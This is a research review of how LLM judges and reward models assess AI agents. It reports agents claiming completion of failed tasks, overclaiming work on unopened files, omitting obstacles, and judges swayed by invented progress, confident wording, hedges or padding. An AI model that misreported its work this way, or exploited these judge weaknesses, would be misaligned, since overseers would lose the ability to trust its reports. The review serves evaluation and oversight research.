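Faults that don't change the outcome would matter little if they were rare. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for such faults in runs that had passed τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated retail and airline customers. They used GPT-5 as the judge and gave it the company's policy, the expected solution and the whole transcript.

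A success counted as clean only if the agent acted within the policy, described the policy correctly, claimed only actions it had taken, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question.

| Agent | Domain | Successful runs | Successful and clean | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
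| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Counting violations changes the ranking of the agents. Mistral beats Kimi on retail tasks if only the outcome counts, but Kimi is well ahead when violations count too. Counting violations also makes the agents look much less reliable. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of retail tasks, but all four were also free of violations on only 24%.

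These figures cover more than faulty tool calls. In the airline runs, actions that broke the policy made up 35% of violations for GPT-5, 30% for Kimi and 24% for Mistral. Many of the other violations were false statements about the policy or the data, such as a wrong refund calculation. A judge could find these without detecting any faulty tool calls.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed 94% to 95% of them, depending on the agent. They did not do the same check on the successes the judge had passed, so we don't know how many violations it missed, and the true share of successes with a violation could be higher.

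The share of accepted runs found to have faults also depends heavily on which rules count. Ghafouri ran a rule-based checker on 587 medical runs that the benchmark had accepted, and it flagged only 9 (1.5%). In each of the 9, the agent was right not to place an order but had never retrieved the laboratory result that justified this. The checker covered only a short list of required steps and values, and the tasks were much shorter than τ-bench's. The benchmark's own grader can't be relied on to catch even these omissions, since it accepted all 38 runs from which Ghafouri had deliberately removed a required laboratory test.

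### A judge whose notes never reached the release gate

A judge's observation helps a deployed system only if something acts on it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, along with the judge and the automatic pass-or-fail gate in its testing system. The conversations came from a test program rather than real customers. Human reviewers read the transcripts and tool calls and recorded recurring problems.

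In one batch, the automated system caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems reviewers had found. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, though reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Zhang and colleagues argue that most of these misses happen after the judge has noticed a problem, and they identify three causes.

Whether a judge notices a fault depends partly on how much of the conversation it scores at once. In one conversation, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and says to confirm the order anyway. A judge has to compare the allergy with items added earlier to see the danger, so one that scores only the latest reply may find it polite and miss the problem. The system caught mistakes that span several turns least often, such as a phantom item in the cart or a confirmation applied to the wrong proposal.

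The rubric is another cause. It has three categories: customer intent, personalisation and brand voice. Reviewers found 30 recurring problems across all the batches, and half of them concerned the state of the order, safeguards, recovery from interruptions or safety, none of which has a category. The judge wrote notes about suspected bugs for 125 of the 220 conversations in one set. By a keyword count, 114 of these notes described trouble with the cart or with confirming an order, and the judge filed 113 of those under brand voice.

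The third cause is that the gate never used the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. None of the 125 notes led to a failure. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not responded. It passed all 144 in which the agent had responded and the judge had written a note.

A gate like this also makes the true defect rate impossible to estimate from its own reports. The usual correction for an imperfect test, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, is

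$$\hat\pi = \frac{p_{\text{app}} + s_p - 1}{s_e + s_p - 1}$$

where $p_{\text{app}}$ is the share of conversations the gate fails, $s_e$ is its recall and $s_p$ is the share of good conversations it passes. If a gate with a recall of 20% and no false alarms fails 10% of conversations, the estimated defect rate is 50%. If it fails none, the estimate is zero however many defects there are.

The evidence about the gate is conclusive, since it shows up in the code and in every logged conversation. The claim that the judge usually notices the defects is much weaker, because nobody matched its notes to the defects that the reviewers had confirmed, and some notes may describe problems that weren't there. The judge wrote a note about 57% of conversations. Two people independently annotated a sample of 80 without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, for a combined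 total of 16 different conversations, or 20% of the sample. The annotators may have missed some, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many of the judge's notes were false alarms. Connecting the notes to the gate without checking them first could therefore block many good conversations.

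## Does the agent's own account outweigh the record of what it did?

An agent's reasoning and final reply give its account of its work, while the tool calls and their results record what it did. When the two conflict, a judge should go by the record. But the step-checking judge in Mohammadi's tests accepted most of the invented promises that no tool result supported. To find out how often judges trust the account over the record, researchers have rewritten agents' reasoning while leaving the record unchanged, and have collected failed runs that the agent reported as completed.

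### Rewriting only the reasoning

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested nine judges on 800 runs by agents that carry out tasks on websites, such as booking a hotel or finding a product. Each of the $K$ steps in a run consists of an observation $o_i$ (usually a screenshot), the agent's reasoning $c_i$ and its action $a_i$. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the reasoning at every step and left everything else alone:

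$$T = (o_i, c_i, a_i)_{i=1}^{K} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \tilde T = (o_i, \tilde c_i, a_i)_{i=1}^{K}$$

The agent does exactly the same things in both versions, so the correct verdict is the same too.

Two of the five kinds of rewriting changed only the style of the reasoning, making it sound more confident or more careful. The other three changed its claims by adding invented progress, blaming invented problems with the website, or redefining the task so that the agent's actions seemed to fulfil it.

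A more confident style raised the judges' false positive rates by 5 to 10 percentage points. Invented progress raised them by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, a small open model. The careful style had relatively little effect, even though the same model replaced every thought in that condition too. It therefore serves as a rough control, and rewriting alone can't explain the large effect of invented progress.

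The paper's headline increase of up to 90% is relative to each judge's original false positive rate. The table shows the relative and absolute increases for three judges.

| Judge | Kind of rewriting | Original false positive rate | After rewriting | Increase in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Invented progress | 29% | 56% | 27.3 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Invented website problems | 16% | 23% | 7.8 | 50% |
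| o4-mini | Invented website problems | 6% | 14% | 7.5 | 117% |

o4-mini has the largest relative increase because it made so few mistakes to begin with. Even after the rewriting, it accepted a smaller share of failed runs than GPT-4o did before.

The study also measures how often a judge that correctly rejected a failed run accepts it after the rewriting:

$$\text{flip rate} = \Pr\big[J(\tilde T) = \text{success} \mid J(T) = \text{failure}\big]$$

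With invented progress, GPT-4o's flip rate was 41.8%. The published rates imply that 360 of the 800 runs had failed and that GPT-4o had correctly rejected 255 of them. It therefore changed about 107 verdicts from failure to success and only about eight from success to failure, which is too one-sided to be random variation between gradings.

In one run, the agent had to find a hot spring package in Beppu, Japan, from March 30 to April 2, but it clicked on March 31 as the check-in date. In its original reasoning, the agent wrote only that it needed to select March 30, and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the wrong date and rejected the run. After the reasoning was rewritten to state that the agent had selected March 30 and the system had confirmed it, Gemini accepted the run, even though the action history still showed the click on March 31.

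In other cases, the judge lowered its standard for success. One agent had to list cruises through the Suez Canal, found none and said so. When the rewritten reasoning described this as an exhaustive search, Gemini accepted the absence of cruises as a valid result. Another agent had to find the highest price paid for a high-rise apartment in a San Francisco neighbourhood, but found only the sale of an office complex. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted the run once the reasoning was rewritten to sound confident and analytical. The judge can reach these verdicts without believing anything false about the agent's actions, so checking each claim against the screenshots wouldn't be enough to prevent them.

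GPT-5 labelled 500 of the runs as successes or failures, and the labels for the rest came from benchmark annotations. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all 50 tasks in a sample. But the figures published for other models on that sample imply that it contained only two or four successes, compared with 440 among the 800 runs, so the agreement is weak evidence that GPT-5 recognises success reliably. Wrong labels could distort the false positive rates, but they can't explain why a judge gives different verdicts on the same actions.

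Judges might rely on the reasoning because they interpret screenshots poorly. To test this, the researchers replaced each screenshot with a text caption written by GPT-5 mini. Invented progress then raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 17.5 points (76%), compared with 27.3 points (94%) with screenshots. Difficulty with images may explain part of the effect, but most of it remained when the whole transcript was text. The captions may also have left out details that contradicted the reasoning.

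Another experiment varied the agents' instructions instead of rewriting anything afterwards. The researchers ran two agents, both based on GPT-5 mini, on 50 web tasks. They told one to report problems plainly and the other to use confident language and treat problems as minor. The two agents succeeded about equally often, but GPT-4o overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 22.9 percentage points, and GLM-4.1V overestimated it by 19.6. The resulting transcripts are closer to what a real agent might produce, though the instructions could also have changed what the agents did.

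### Warnings, longer thinking and removing the reasoning

The simplest remedy in *Gaming the Judge* was to warn the judge to base its decision on the actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's thoughts blindly. With this warning, invented progress raised false positives by 18 points instead of 27 for GPT-4o, and by 3 points instead of 7.5 for both o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. For Pixtral-12B, a small open model, the increase fell only from 36 to 32 points. Having the judge first list the task's key requirements also helped some judges, but less consistently.

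Majority voting over many verdicts made little difference. The paper gives GPT-4o's increase under invented progress as about 93% with 4 votes and 84% with 32. These must be relative figures, because a rate that starts at 29% can't rise by 93 points. In absolute terms, the extra votes reduced the increase from about 27 points to about 25. A small reduction would be expected if the judge makes the same mistake each time, since voting removes only random errors. Longer thinking helped more. When Claude Sonnet 4 could think for 8,000 tokens instead of 1,000, its increase fell from 36% to 22%, presumably also in relative terms.

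These remedies also lowered recall, the share of successful runs that the judge accepts. The stronger ones lowered it by 10 to 20 points. The researchers suspect that the remedies mostly make judges stricter, not better at telling real progress from invented progress. Comparing false positive rates at equal recall would help settle this. Strictness doesn't explain all the differences between judges, though. On the original transcripts, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 both accepted 84% of successful runs, but GPT-5 mini had a false positive rate of 8%, compared with 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.

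A judge that doesn't see the reasoning can't be swayed by this kind of rewriting. But removing the reasoning also lowered recall on ordinary runs, by as much as 13 points for o4-mini, and barely improved precision (the share of accepted runs that had succeeded).

Recall probably fell because the record is hard to understand on its own. An action such as "click 147" identifies a button by number, and the agent's reasoning may be the only description of what the button does. The reasoning can therefore help a judge interpret the record, though it can also mislead the judge. If this is why recall fell, adding each button's name to the action history might recover some of the loss, but the study didn't test that.

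Some graders of web agents leave out part of the agent's account or give it less weight than screenshots. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the grader WebJudge doesn't receive the agent's final answer because it may be hallucinated. The paper's own grader receives the answer but gives screenshots precedence over the agent's claims. The paper's grader had a false positive rate of 1% to 8%, compared with at least 22% for WebJudge. It also uses a newer model, more detailed rubrics and a different way of selecting screenshots, so the precedence rule may account for only part of the improvement.

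### Failed tasks that agents report as completed

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies false success, where an agent reports a failed task as completed. Most of the evidence comes from τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. In τ²-bench, a program compares the final state of the database with the state a correct run would produce.

Of 9,876 runs by eight model families, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted these failures by searching the agent's closing message for certain phrases. A run counted as a false success if the message claimed completion, with phrases such as "successfully" or "has been", and did not admit failure, with phrases such as "I cannot". It counted as an honest failure if the message contained only an admission. There were 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. A human reader agreed with 91.5% of the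 labels in a sample of 200. False successes made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system.

Five judges then had to say whether the agent had completed the task and how confident they were. Advani turned each answer into a failure score $s$, which is high when the judge is confident that the agent failed. The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a randomly chosen false success $F$ and a randomly chosen true success $T$, it equals

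$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\big[s(F) > s(T)\big] + \tfrac12 \Pr\big[s(F) = s(T)\big]$$

A judge that always gives the false success the higher score has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has an AUROC of about 0.5. Unlike precision, AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

| Judge | Whole transcript | Closing message removed | All agent prose removed | Task specification added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
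| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | – |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | – |

No judge reached 0.65 under any condition. The judges did no better than 0.59 with two further prompts, one asking them to work through a checklist and the other to go through the conversation turn by turn.

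The judges also gave false successes lower failure scores than honest failures in roughly 70% to 82% of pairs, depending on the judge and prompt (AUROC 0.18 to 0.30). Advani describes these scores as anti-correlated with the truth. But both runs in each pair had failed, and an admission of failure is good evidence of failure, so a judge can reasonably be more confident that the honest run failed. The pattern would matter more if the scores were used as a reward, because an agent that failed would then earn more by claiming success.

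### How much the closing message explains

Removing the agent's closing message raised the five judges' average AUROC only from 0.53 to 0.56, and removing everything the agent wrote gave 0.54. With about 95 false successes and 105 true ones, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so most of the changes for individual judges could be chance. Advani's explanation is that judges treat confident closing language as evidence of completion, but if that were the whole cause, removing the closing message should have helped much more.

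The judge still preferred false successes to honest failures in those conditions. Every AUROC for that comparison was 0.30 or lower, even when the judge saw only the customer's requests, the tool calls and their results. The record must therefore also make false successes look more complete, perhaps because an agent that gives up makes fewer changes to the database.

In a small experiment, Advani tested the effect of the closing message more directly. GPT-4o rewrote only the closing message of 50 honest failures so that it confidently reported success. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 runs (24%) that had contained an explicit admission of failure. So the closing message affects verdicts, but in about three quarters of these runs the rest of the transcript was enough for the judge to keep its original verdict.

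The labels may be another reason the judges did badly. They depend on the wording of the closing message and the final state of the database, not on whether the agent did what it claimed. Suppose an agent refunds the right amount to the wrong card and writes that the refund has been processed. The run fails and counts as a false success, although the agent's statement is true and the record confirms it. To reject this run, a judge has to know which card was correct, and disbelieving the agent wouldn't help.

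Advani gave three of the judges that kind of information by adding the benchmark's task specification, including the expected actions. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an AUROC of 0.632. Advani compares this with the 0.640 it reached without the closing message, and concludes that judges have the information but fail to use it. However, Advani added the specification to the whole transcript, including the closing message, and Sonnet's AUROC on that transcript without the specification was 0.576, so it seems to have helped a little. GPT-4o improved by a similar amount, and Llama didn't. Nobody combined the specification with the removal of the closing message.

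The judges did poorly even with the specification, so missing information about the goal doesn't fully explain their performance either. They may have lacked information about the run itself. Advani describes a text version of the transcripts for the classifiers that cuts tool arguments to 200 characters and tool results to 300. If the judges received the same version, they couldn't have seen all the details they needed to check.

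Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, a benchmark where coding agents use simulated apps for email, payments and music. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so the labels don't depend on wording. There were 1,425 false successes and 454 honest failures. Judges saw the agent's sequence of calls, such as reading a shopping cart or posting an order, but none of its prose. With the calls alone, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.39. It rose to 0.54, the best result for any judge, when the prompt also included the task and a note that read-only calls can't complete a task that requires changes.

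This result doesn't show that judges fail to detect false success when there is no prose to mislead them. The judges were asked whether the agent had completed its task, but the test compares false successes with honest failures and contains no successful runs. The right answer was always no, and a judge that confidently gave it every time would have had an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

### Simple classifiers that did better

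Advani also trained classifiers on labelled runs. They represent a text by the words and word pairs it contains, giving more weight to those that are rare in other texts, and combine these weights into a score. On τ²-bench, the classifiers used the closing message to distinguish false from true successes, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks absent from the training data. The best judge reached 0.64. A classifier takes about a millisecond per run, and a judge about four seconds.

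The paper's comparison of how many false successes each method would catch overstates the classifier's advantage. If reviewers could check 10% of runs, the classifier would reportedly find 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. But the published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and nearly half of the judge's. On the judge's test set, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs could find only about 21% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, so the comparison of 0.83 with 0.64 is more reliable.

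The classifiers also had the advantage of training on hundreds of labelled examples from the same companies' customer service, while the judges had seen none. When a classifier trained on airline tasks assessed retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC dropped to between 0.66 and 0.70, not far above the best judge. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised the simplest classifier's AUROC to between 0.79 and 0.83.

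It is less clear what the classifiers detect on τ²-bench. By definition, every false success there includes a phrase claiming completion and none admitting failure, but Advani didn't filter the true successes in the same way. A classifier could therefore do better than chance just by recognising those phrases. Advani's checks are some evidence against this. Ignoring the 30 most informative words and phrases hardly changed the result, and a classifier trained on everything except the closing message did almost as well as one trained on that message alone. But in these checks, the same tasks appeared in the training and test data, so the classifier could have learned which tasks agents usually fail. A cleaner test would drop the true successes whose closing messages lack the same kind of claim, and would test the classifier on tasks that weren't in its training data.

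On AppWorld, a classifier reached 0.95 using only the sequence of calls. All of those runs had failed, so it learned to predict whether an agent would admit its failure, which is less useful for monitoring than detecting the failure itself. Even on τ²-bench, half of the runs the classifier flagged at the 10% rate were false alarms. Advani therefore recommends using it to choose which runs people should review.

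### Ordinary reports and newer judges

Agents' accounts are often misleading even when nobody rewrites them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on twelve recent models to review sets of files. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one distinctive line of it, yet in 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unopened files. The agents that made false claims also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had opened every file. A grader that accepted the agents' final reports would have passed many of these incomplete reviews.

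Most of the judges in both main studies date from 2024 and 2025, and the best evidence on newer ones points the other way. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had judges assess code changes that agents had written to fix software bugs. Across 2,100 combinations of agent and bug, Li randomly varied whether the judge saw the code alone, with the agent's final message, or with a message about a different bug. The judges included GPT-6 Sol, a 2026 model. Adding the agent's message did not make them accept significantly more failed changes on average, and the largest increase was 0.40 points.

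The studies used different tasks as well as different judges. A code change is short and is itself the agent's work, so a judge can assess it without the agent's description. A web run may have dozens of screenshots, with the decisive click in only one. Li also used messages that agents actually wrote, which may be less misleading than reasoning rewritten to invent progress. Testing GPT-6 Sol on the rewritten web runs would show how much of the difference in results comes from the judge.

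Newer judges still make mistakes when there is no account to mislead them. In Li's tests with the code alone, judges accepted failed changes more often when they came from more capable agents. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of people instead of agents working on computers. Each person carried out two closely related instructions, and the researchers then swapped the recordings, so that each showed competent work on the wrong request, such as a logo with a pentagon where the instruction asked for a triangle.

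The harder recordings were chosen because three other models had often misjudged them. On these, GPT-5.5 with tools for inspecting the screenshots rejected 90.0% of the mismatched recordings but accepted only 71.8% of the matched ones. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 75.4% and accepted 76.7%. On the easier recordings, the two judges averaged 93% and 95% across matched and mismatched recordings. A judge that accepts a failed run may therefore have overlooked the error in the record rather than believed the agent.

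Explicit instructions to compare the account with the record help newer judges considerably. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked the claims in coding agents' reports against the transcripts. Of 435 reports, 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. When GPT-6 Astra was simply asked to look for such claims, it found 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of its flags were correct. When it had to check each claim in turn, with a list of common kinds of misreporting, it found 87.0%, and 90.9% of its flags were correct. The structured check, but not the simple request, caught an agent that claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling when its code loaded more items only after the user clicked a button.

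Some of that improvement may come from a better fit with the labels, because the same researchers wrote both the list and the labelling rules. GPT-6 Astra was also asked directly about the report, so the experiment doesn't show whether a false report would sway the model's verdict on the work. Yang and colleagues propose testing this by keeping the record fixed and varying the report.

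## How do caveats, confident wording and other surface features change scores?

An agent's report can mislead even when every sentence in it is true, because the agent may not mention that it skipped a step. A caveat would fix this, but agents are less likely to learn to write caveats if graders mark them down. Caveats differ in what they tell the reader, and a good grader should treat them differently. In the refund case, they might look like this:

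| Caveat | Example | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Empty hedge | "I'm not completely sure, but your refund of €80 is on its way," when the record confirms the refund | Stay about the same, because the answer is right |
| Calibrated uncertainty | "There is an 80% chance that the money arrives by Friday" | Rise if such estimates come true about 80% of the time |
| Disclosure | "I did not check whether the order was eligible" | Be lower than if the agent had made the check, but higher than if it had skipped it and said nothing |

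Most of the experiments test empty hedges.

### Hedges added to unchanged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) presents EMBER, a benchmark that adds hedges and confident phrases to answers without changing their content. It uses the 20 hedges and 20 confident phrases that language models produced most often, sampling the more common ones more frequently. GPT-4o inserted the phrases into the answers, and human annotators then checked whether each answer was correct and fixed unnatural wording.

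In one half of the benchmark, a judge sees a factual question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decides whether the model's answer is correct. The table shows how often five judges accepted GPT-4's answers, of which 844 were right and 156 were wrong.

| Judge | Right, plain | Right, confident | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 90% | 48% | 53% | 13% |
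| Llama 3 70B | 95% | 94% | 92% | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 78% | 77% | 15% | 10% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 87% | 89% | 8% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 91% | 74% | 18% | 11% |

GPT-4o accepted right answers 19 points less often when they were hedged, even though the prompt contained the reference answer. Four of the five judges also accepted fewer wrong answers with hedges, so part of the effect is that they became stricter. But GPT-4o also got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as the gap between its acceptance rates for the two shrank from 75 points to 62. For Llama 3 70B, the gap grew slightly.

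A judge might reasonably treat some of the hedges as refusals to answer. One answer begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then gives a definite answer. Milder hedges such as "I think" could therefore have a smaller effect. Hedging barely affected human annotators, who marked 100 answers in each version with an accuracy of 87.3% for plain and confident answers and 87.0% for hedged ones.

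The largest effect came from a different test, in which Llama 3 70B compared answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model. It preferred the stronger model's answers 58.6% of the time when neither model's answers had hedges, but only 22.8% of the time when just the stronger model's did. When the same judge had a reference answer, hedging had lowered the share of right answers it accepted by only 3 percentage points. When exactly one of two answers was right, hedging the right one lowered the judge's accuracy from 88.5% to 72.0%.

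Much of this difference may come from comparisons between answers of similar quality. In the test with the largest effect, both answers could be right or both wrong, so even a small penalty for hedging could decide many verdicts. It also makes more sense for a judge to react to a hedge when it has no reference answer, since the hedge may be a sign that the writer was unsure. In EMBER, GPT-4o added hedges whether or not the original model had been unsure, but the judge didn't have that information.

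*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested how well models' own hedges reflect their confidence, which affects how much a judge can learn from them. Thirteen models answered questions from 11 datasets. The paper estimated each model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers and counting how many contradicted it, and calculated the average confidence for each hedge. On a scale from 0 to 1, these averages differed from the model's confidence in new sentences by 0.08 to 0.16 within the same dataset, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on a different one.

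Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Without the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A judge can therefore learn something from whether a model hedged, but usually not much from which hedge it used, such as "perhaps" or "I think".

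### Stated confidence

Reward models have also penalised hedging. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), as in EMBER, plain statements scored highest, with an average reward of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements with confident phrases and −1.86 for hedged ones. In the human preference data the paper examined, annotators were biased against hedges but not in favour of confident phrases, so a reward model trained on such data could learn the penalty from them.

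This is compatible with the human results in EMBER, because those annotators checked answers against a reference, whereas preference data record which response someone liked better. Hedged responses may also be worse in other ways, and comparing chosen and rejected texts can't rule that out.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether stated confidence changes reward model scores. They took responses from RewardBench, a set of response pairs for testing reward models, and made two copies of each that differed only in an added line giving a confidence score. The score was a random number between 7 and 10 in one copy and between 0 and 3 in the other. Reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher stated confidence, whether the response was the better or the worse of its original pair.

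Preferring high confidence in a good answer is sensible. The problem is that the models also preferred it in bad answers. Leng and colleagues therefore trained them further on four versions of each pair. If $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $h$ and $l$ are high and low confidence scores, the training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big)$$

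The first term rewards high confidence in the chosen response, and the second rewards low confidence in the rejected one. Training a Llama 3 8B policy against the corrected reward model reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on GSM8K by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. One weakness of the method is that it rewards low confidence in a rejected response even when that response is correct and high confidence would be appropriate.

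When a program can check the answer, the reward can make honest confidence the best strategy. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a reward scheme as two functions of the stated confidence $c$, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. Suppose a right answer earns $1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-c^2$. A policy that is right with probability $p$ can expect

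$$p\big(1-(1-c)^2\big)-(1-p)c^2$$

This is highest at $c=p$, where it equals $p^2$. A policy therefore earns the most by reporting its confidence honestly, and a more accurate policy earns more. Without the 1, a policy could get the maximum reward of 0 by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence. The paper sets out conditions under which a scheme encourages both accuracy and calibration.

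### Confident wording in newer graders

Later tests suggest that the best graders are now much less sensitive to confident wording. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, took pairs of responses that people had compared and had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite the better response to sound less assertive and the worse one to sound more assertive. They did the same with length and formatting. The table gives the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong.

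| Grader | Assertive wording | Length | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% | 66.0% | 41.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% | 30.5% | 13.7% |
| Prometheus 7B, a model trained as a judge | 68.4% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 8B), a reward model | 6.3% | 15.5% | 20.4% |
| An earlier Skywork reward model (Llama 8B) | 21.6% | 22.2% | 46.8% |

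Accuracy on the original pairs poorly predicts these figures. Another Llama-based reward model was as accurate as Skywork-Reward-V2 but changed correct verdicts about twice as often across all the cues that Zhou and colleagues tested on reward models.

The lower figures in the table may overstate the effect of the cues, because the metric counts only changes from correct to wrong. Across all twelve cues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed from correct to wrong 384 times and from wrong to correct 291 times, even though every cue favoured the wrong response. Random variation or side effects of the rewriting could explain many of its changes. The cues more clearly affected GPT-3.5 Turbo, which changed from correct to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to correct only 118 times.

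The effect of assertive wording also depends on how the judge scores. In their study of false authorship labels, Tapwal and colleagues also made one of two summaries sound more assertive. This shifted verdicts towards that summary by 4 to 11 percentage points when the judges gave a short explanation, but by at most 2 points when they scored only from their own notes.

None of these tests covers the newest judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but not with hedges. The closest test rewrote responses in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, which changed 29 to 38 more verdicts per 100 than resending the same prompt did. Nearly all the changes went against the emotional response. This may be good judgment, because both responses in each pair were correct and differed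 mainly in clarity, and in one angry rewrite the assistant asks the user whether it really has to spell out the answer.

### Disclosures of work not done

An agent that has skipped part of its work can admit it, say nothing or claim to have done it all. In the file reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied, agents disclosed the gap in only about 20% of the incomplete runs. If graders marked down replies for admitting gaps, they would favour agents that hid them.

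No study seems to have added and removed such a disclosure while keeping the work the same. The closest is Advani's small experiment, but it replaced each admission of failure with a false report of success instead of removing it, and the agents had failed the whole task. Disclosures of a partial gap, such as one unread file or one skipped check, remain untested. It is also unknown whether current judges give calibrated estimates more credit than overconfident ones.

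Judges may also fail to notice a missing disclosure. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a clinical note based on it. Some notes lacked a fact from the consultation, while others contained an added or altered one. The researchers compared the scores of each note with and without its flaw, on a measure where 0.5 is chance. Eight judge designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on missing ones. Fox and colleagues suggest that an omission leaves no text for the judge to check.

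A missing disclosure is a similar gap, though the study didn't test reports by agents. If judges penalised disclosures and overlooked missing ones, agents would learn not to disclose.

A rubric can explicitly reward disclosing limitations. One rubric in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reserves its highest honesty score for responses that volunteer their limitations, and gives one of its lowest to responses that omit a limitation that matters to the user. But a judge that sees only the reply can't tell which limitations are missing, so a policy might earn the credit with a stock sentence about the limits of language models.

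OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, so the models can often report the obstacles when told to. A grader that penalised admissions during training could have caused the increase over GPT-6 Astra, but so could many other changes in training, so the increase isn't evidence of such a grader.

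### Length and formatting

Longer responses are often better. They may answer more of the question, and a numbered list can make instructions easier to follow. A correlation between length and score therefore can't show a "length bias", as Reber and colleagues' work on RATE illustrates.

Controlled edits can separate the effect of length from the effect of content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) added filler to one response in some pairs and cut one response short in others, so the longer response was more complete only in the second kind. All the judges chose the complete response in 88% to 100% of the pairs with a cut-off response.

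The AI judges differed in how they treated responses padded with filler. On an index where 0 means no preference and positive values favour the padded response, Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Llama scored between 0.24 and 0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude preferred the shorter response, at −0.12. Only Llama and the two Gemini models therefore seem to reward length itself.

The newest judges tend to penalise padding. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, padding the worse of two correct answers changed at most 3 in 100 of the 2026 judges' verdicts beyond chance, while padding the better answer changed 10 to 19. The tests were based on an older benchmark that padded only the worse answer. That benchmark would have found almost no effect, because a judge that dislikes padding already prefers the other answer and so keeps its verdict. Researchers should therefore add the surface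 feature they are testing to each response in turn.

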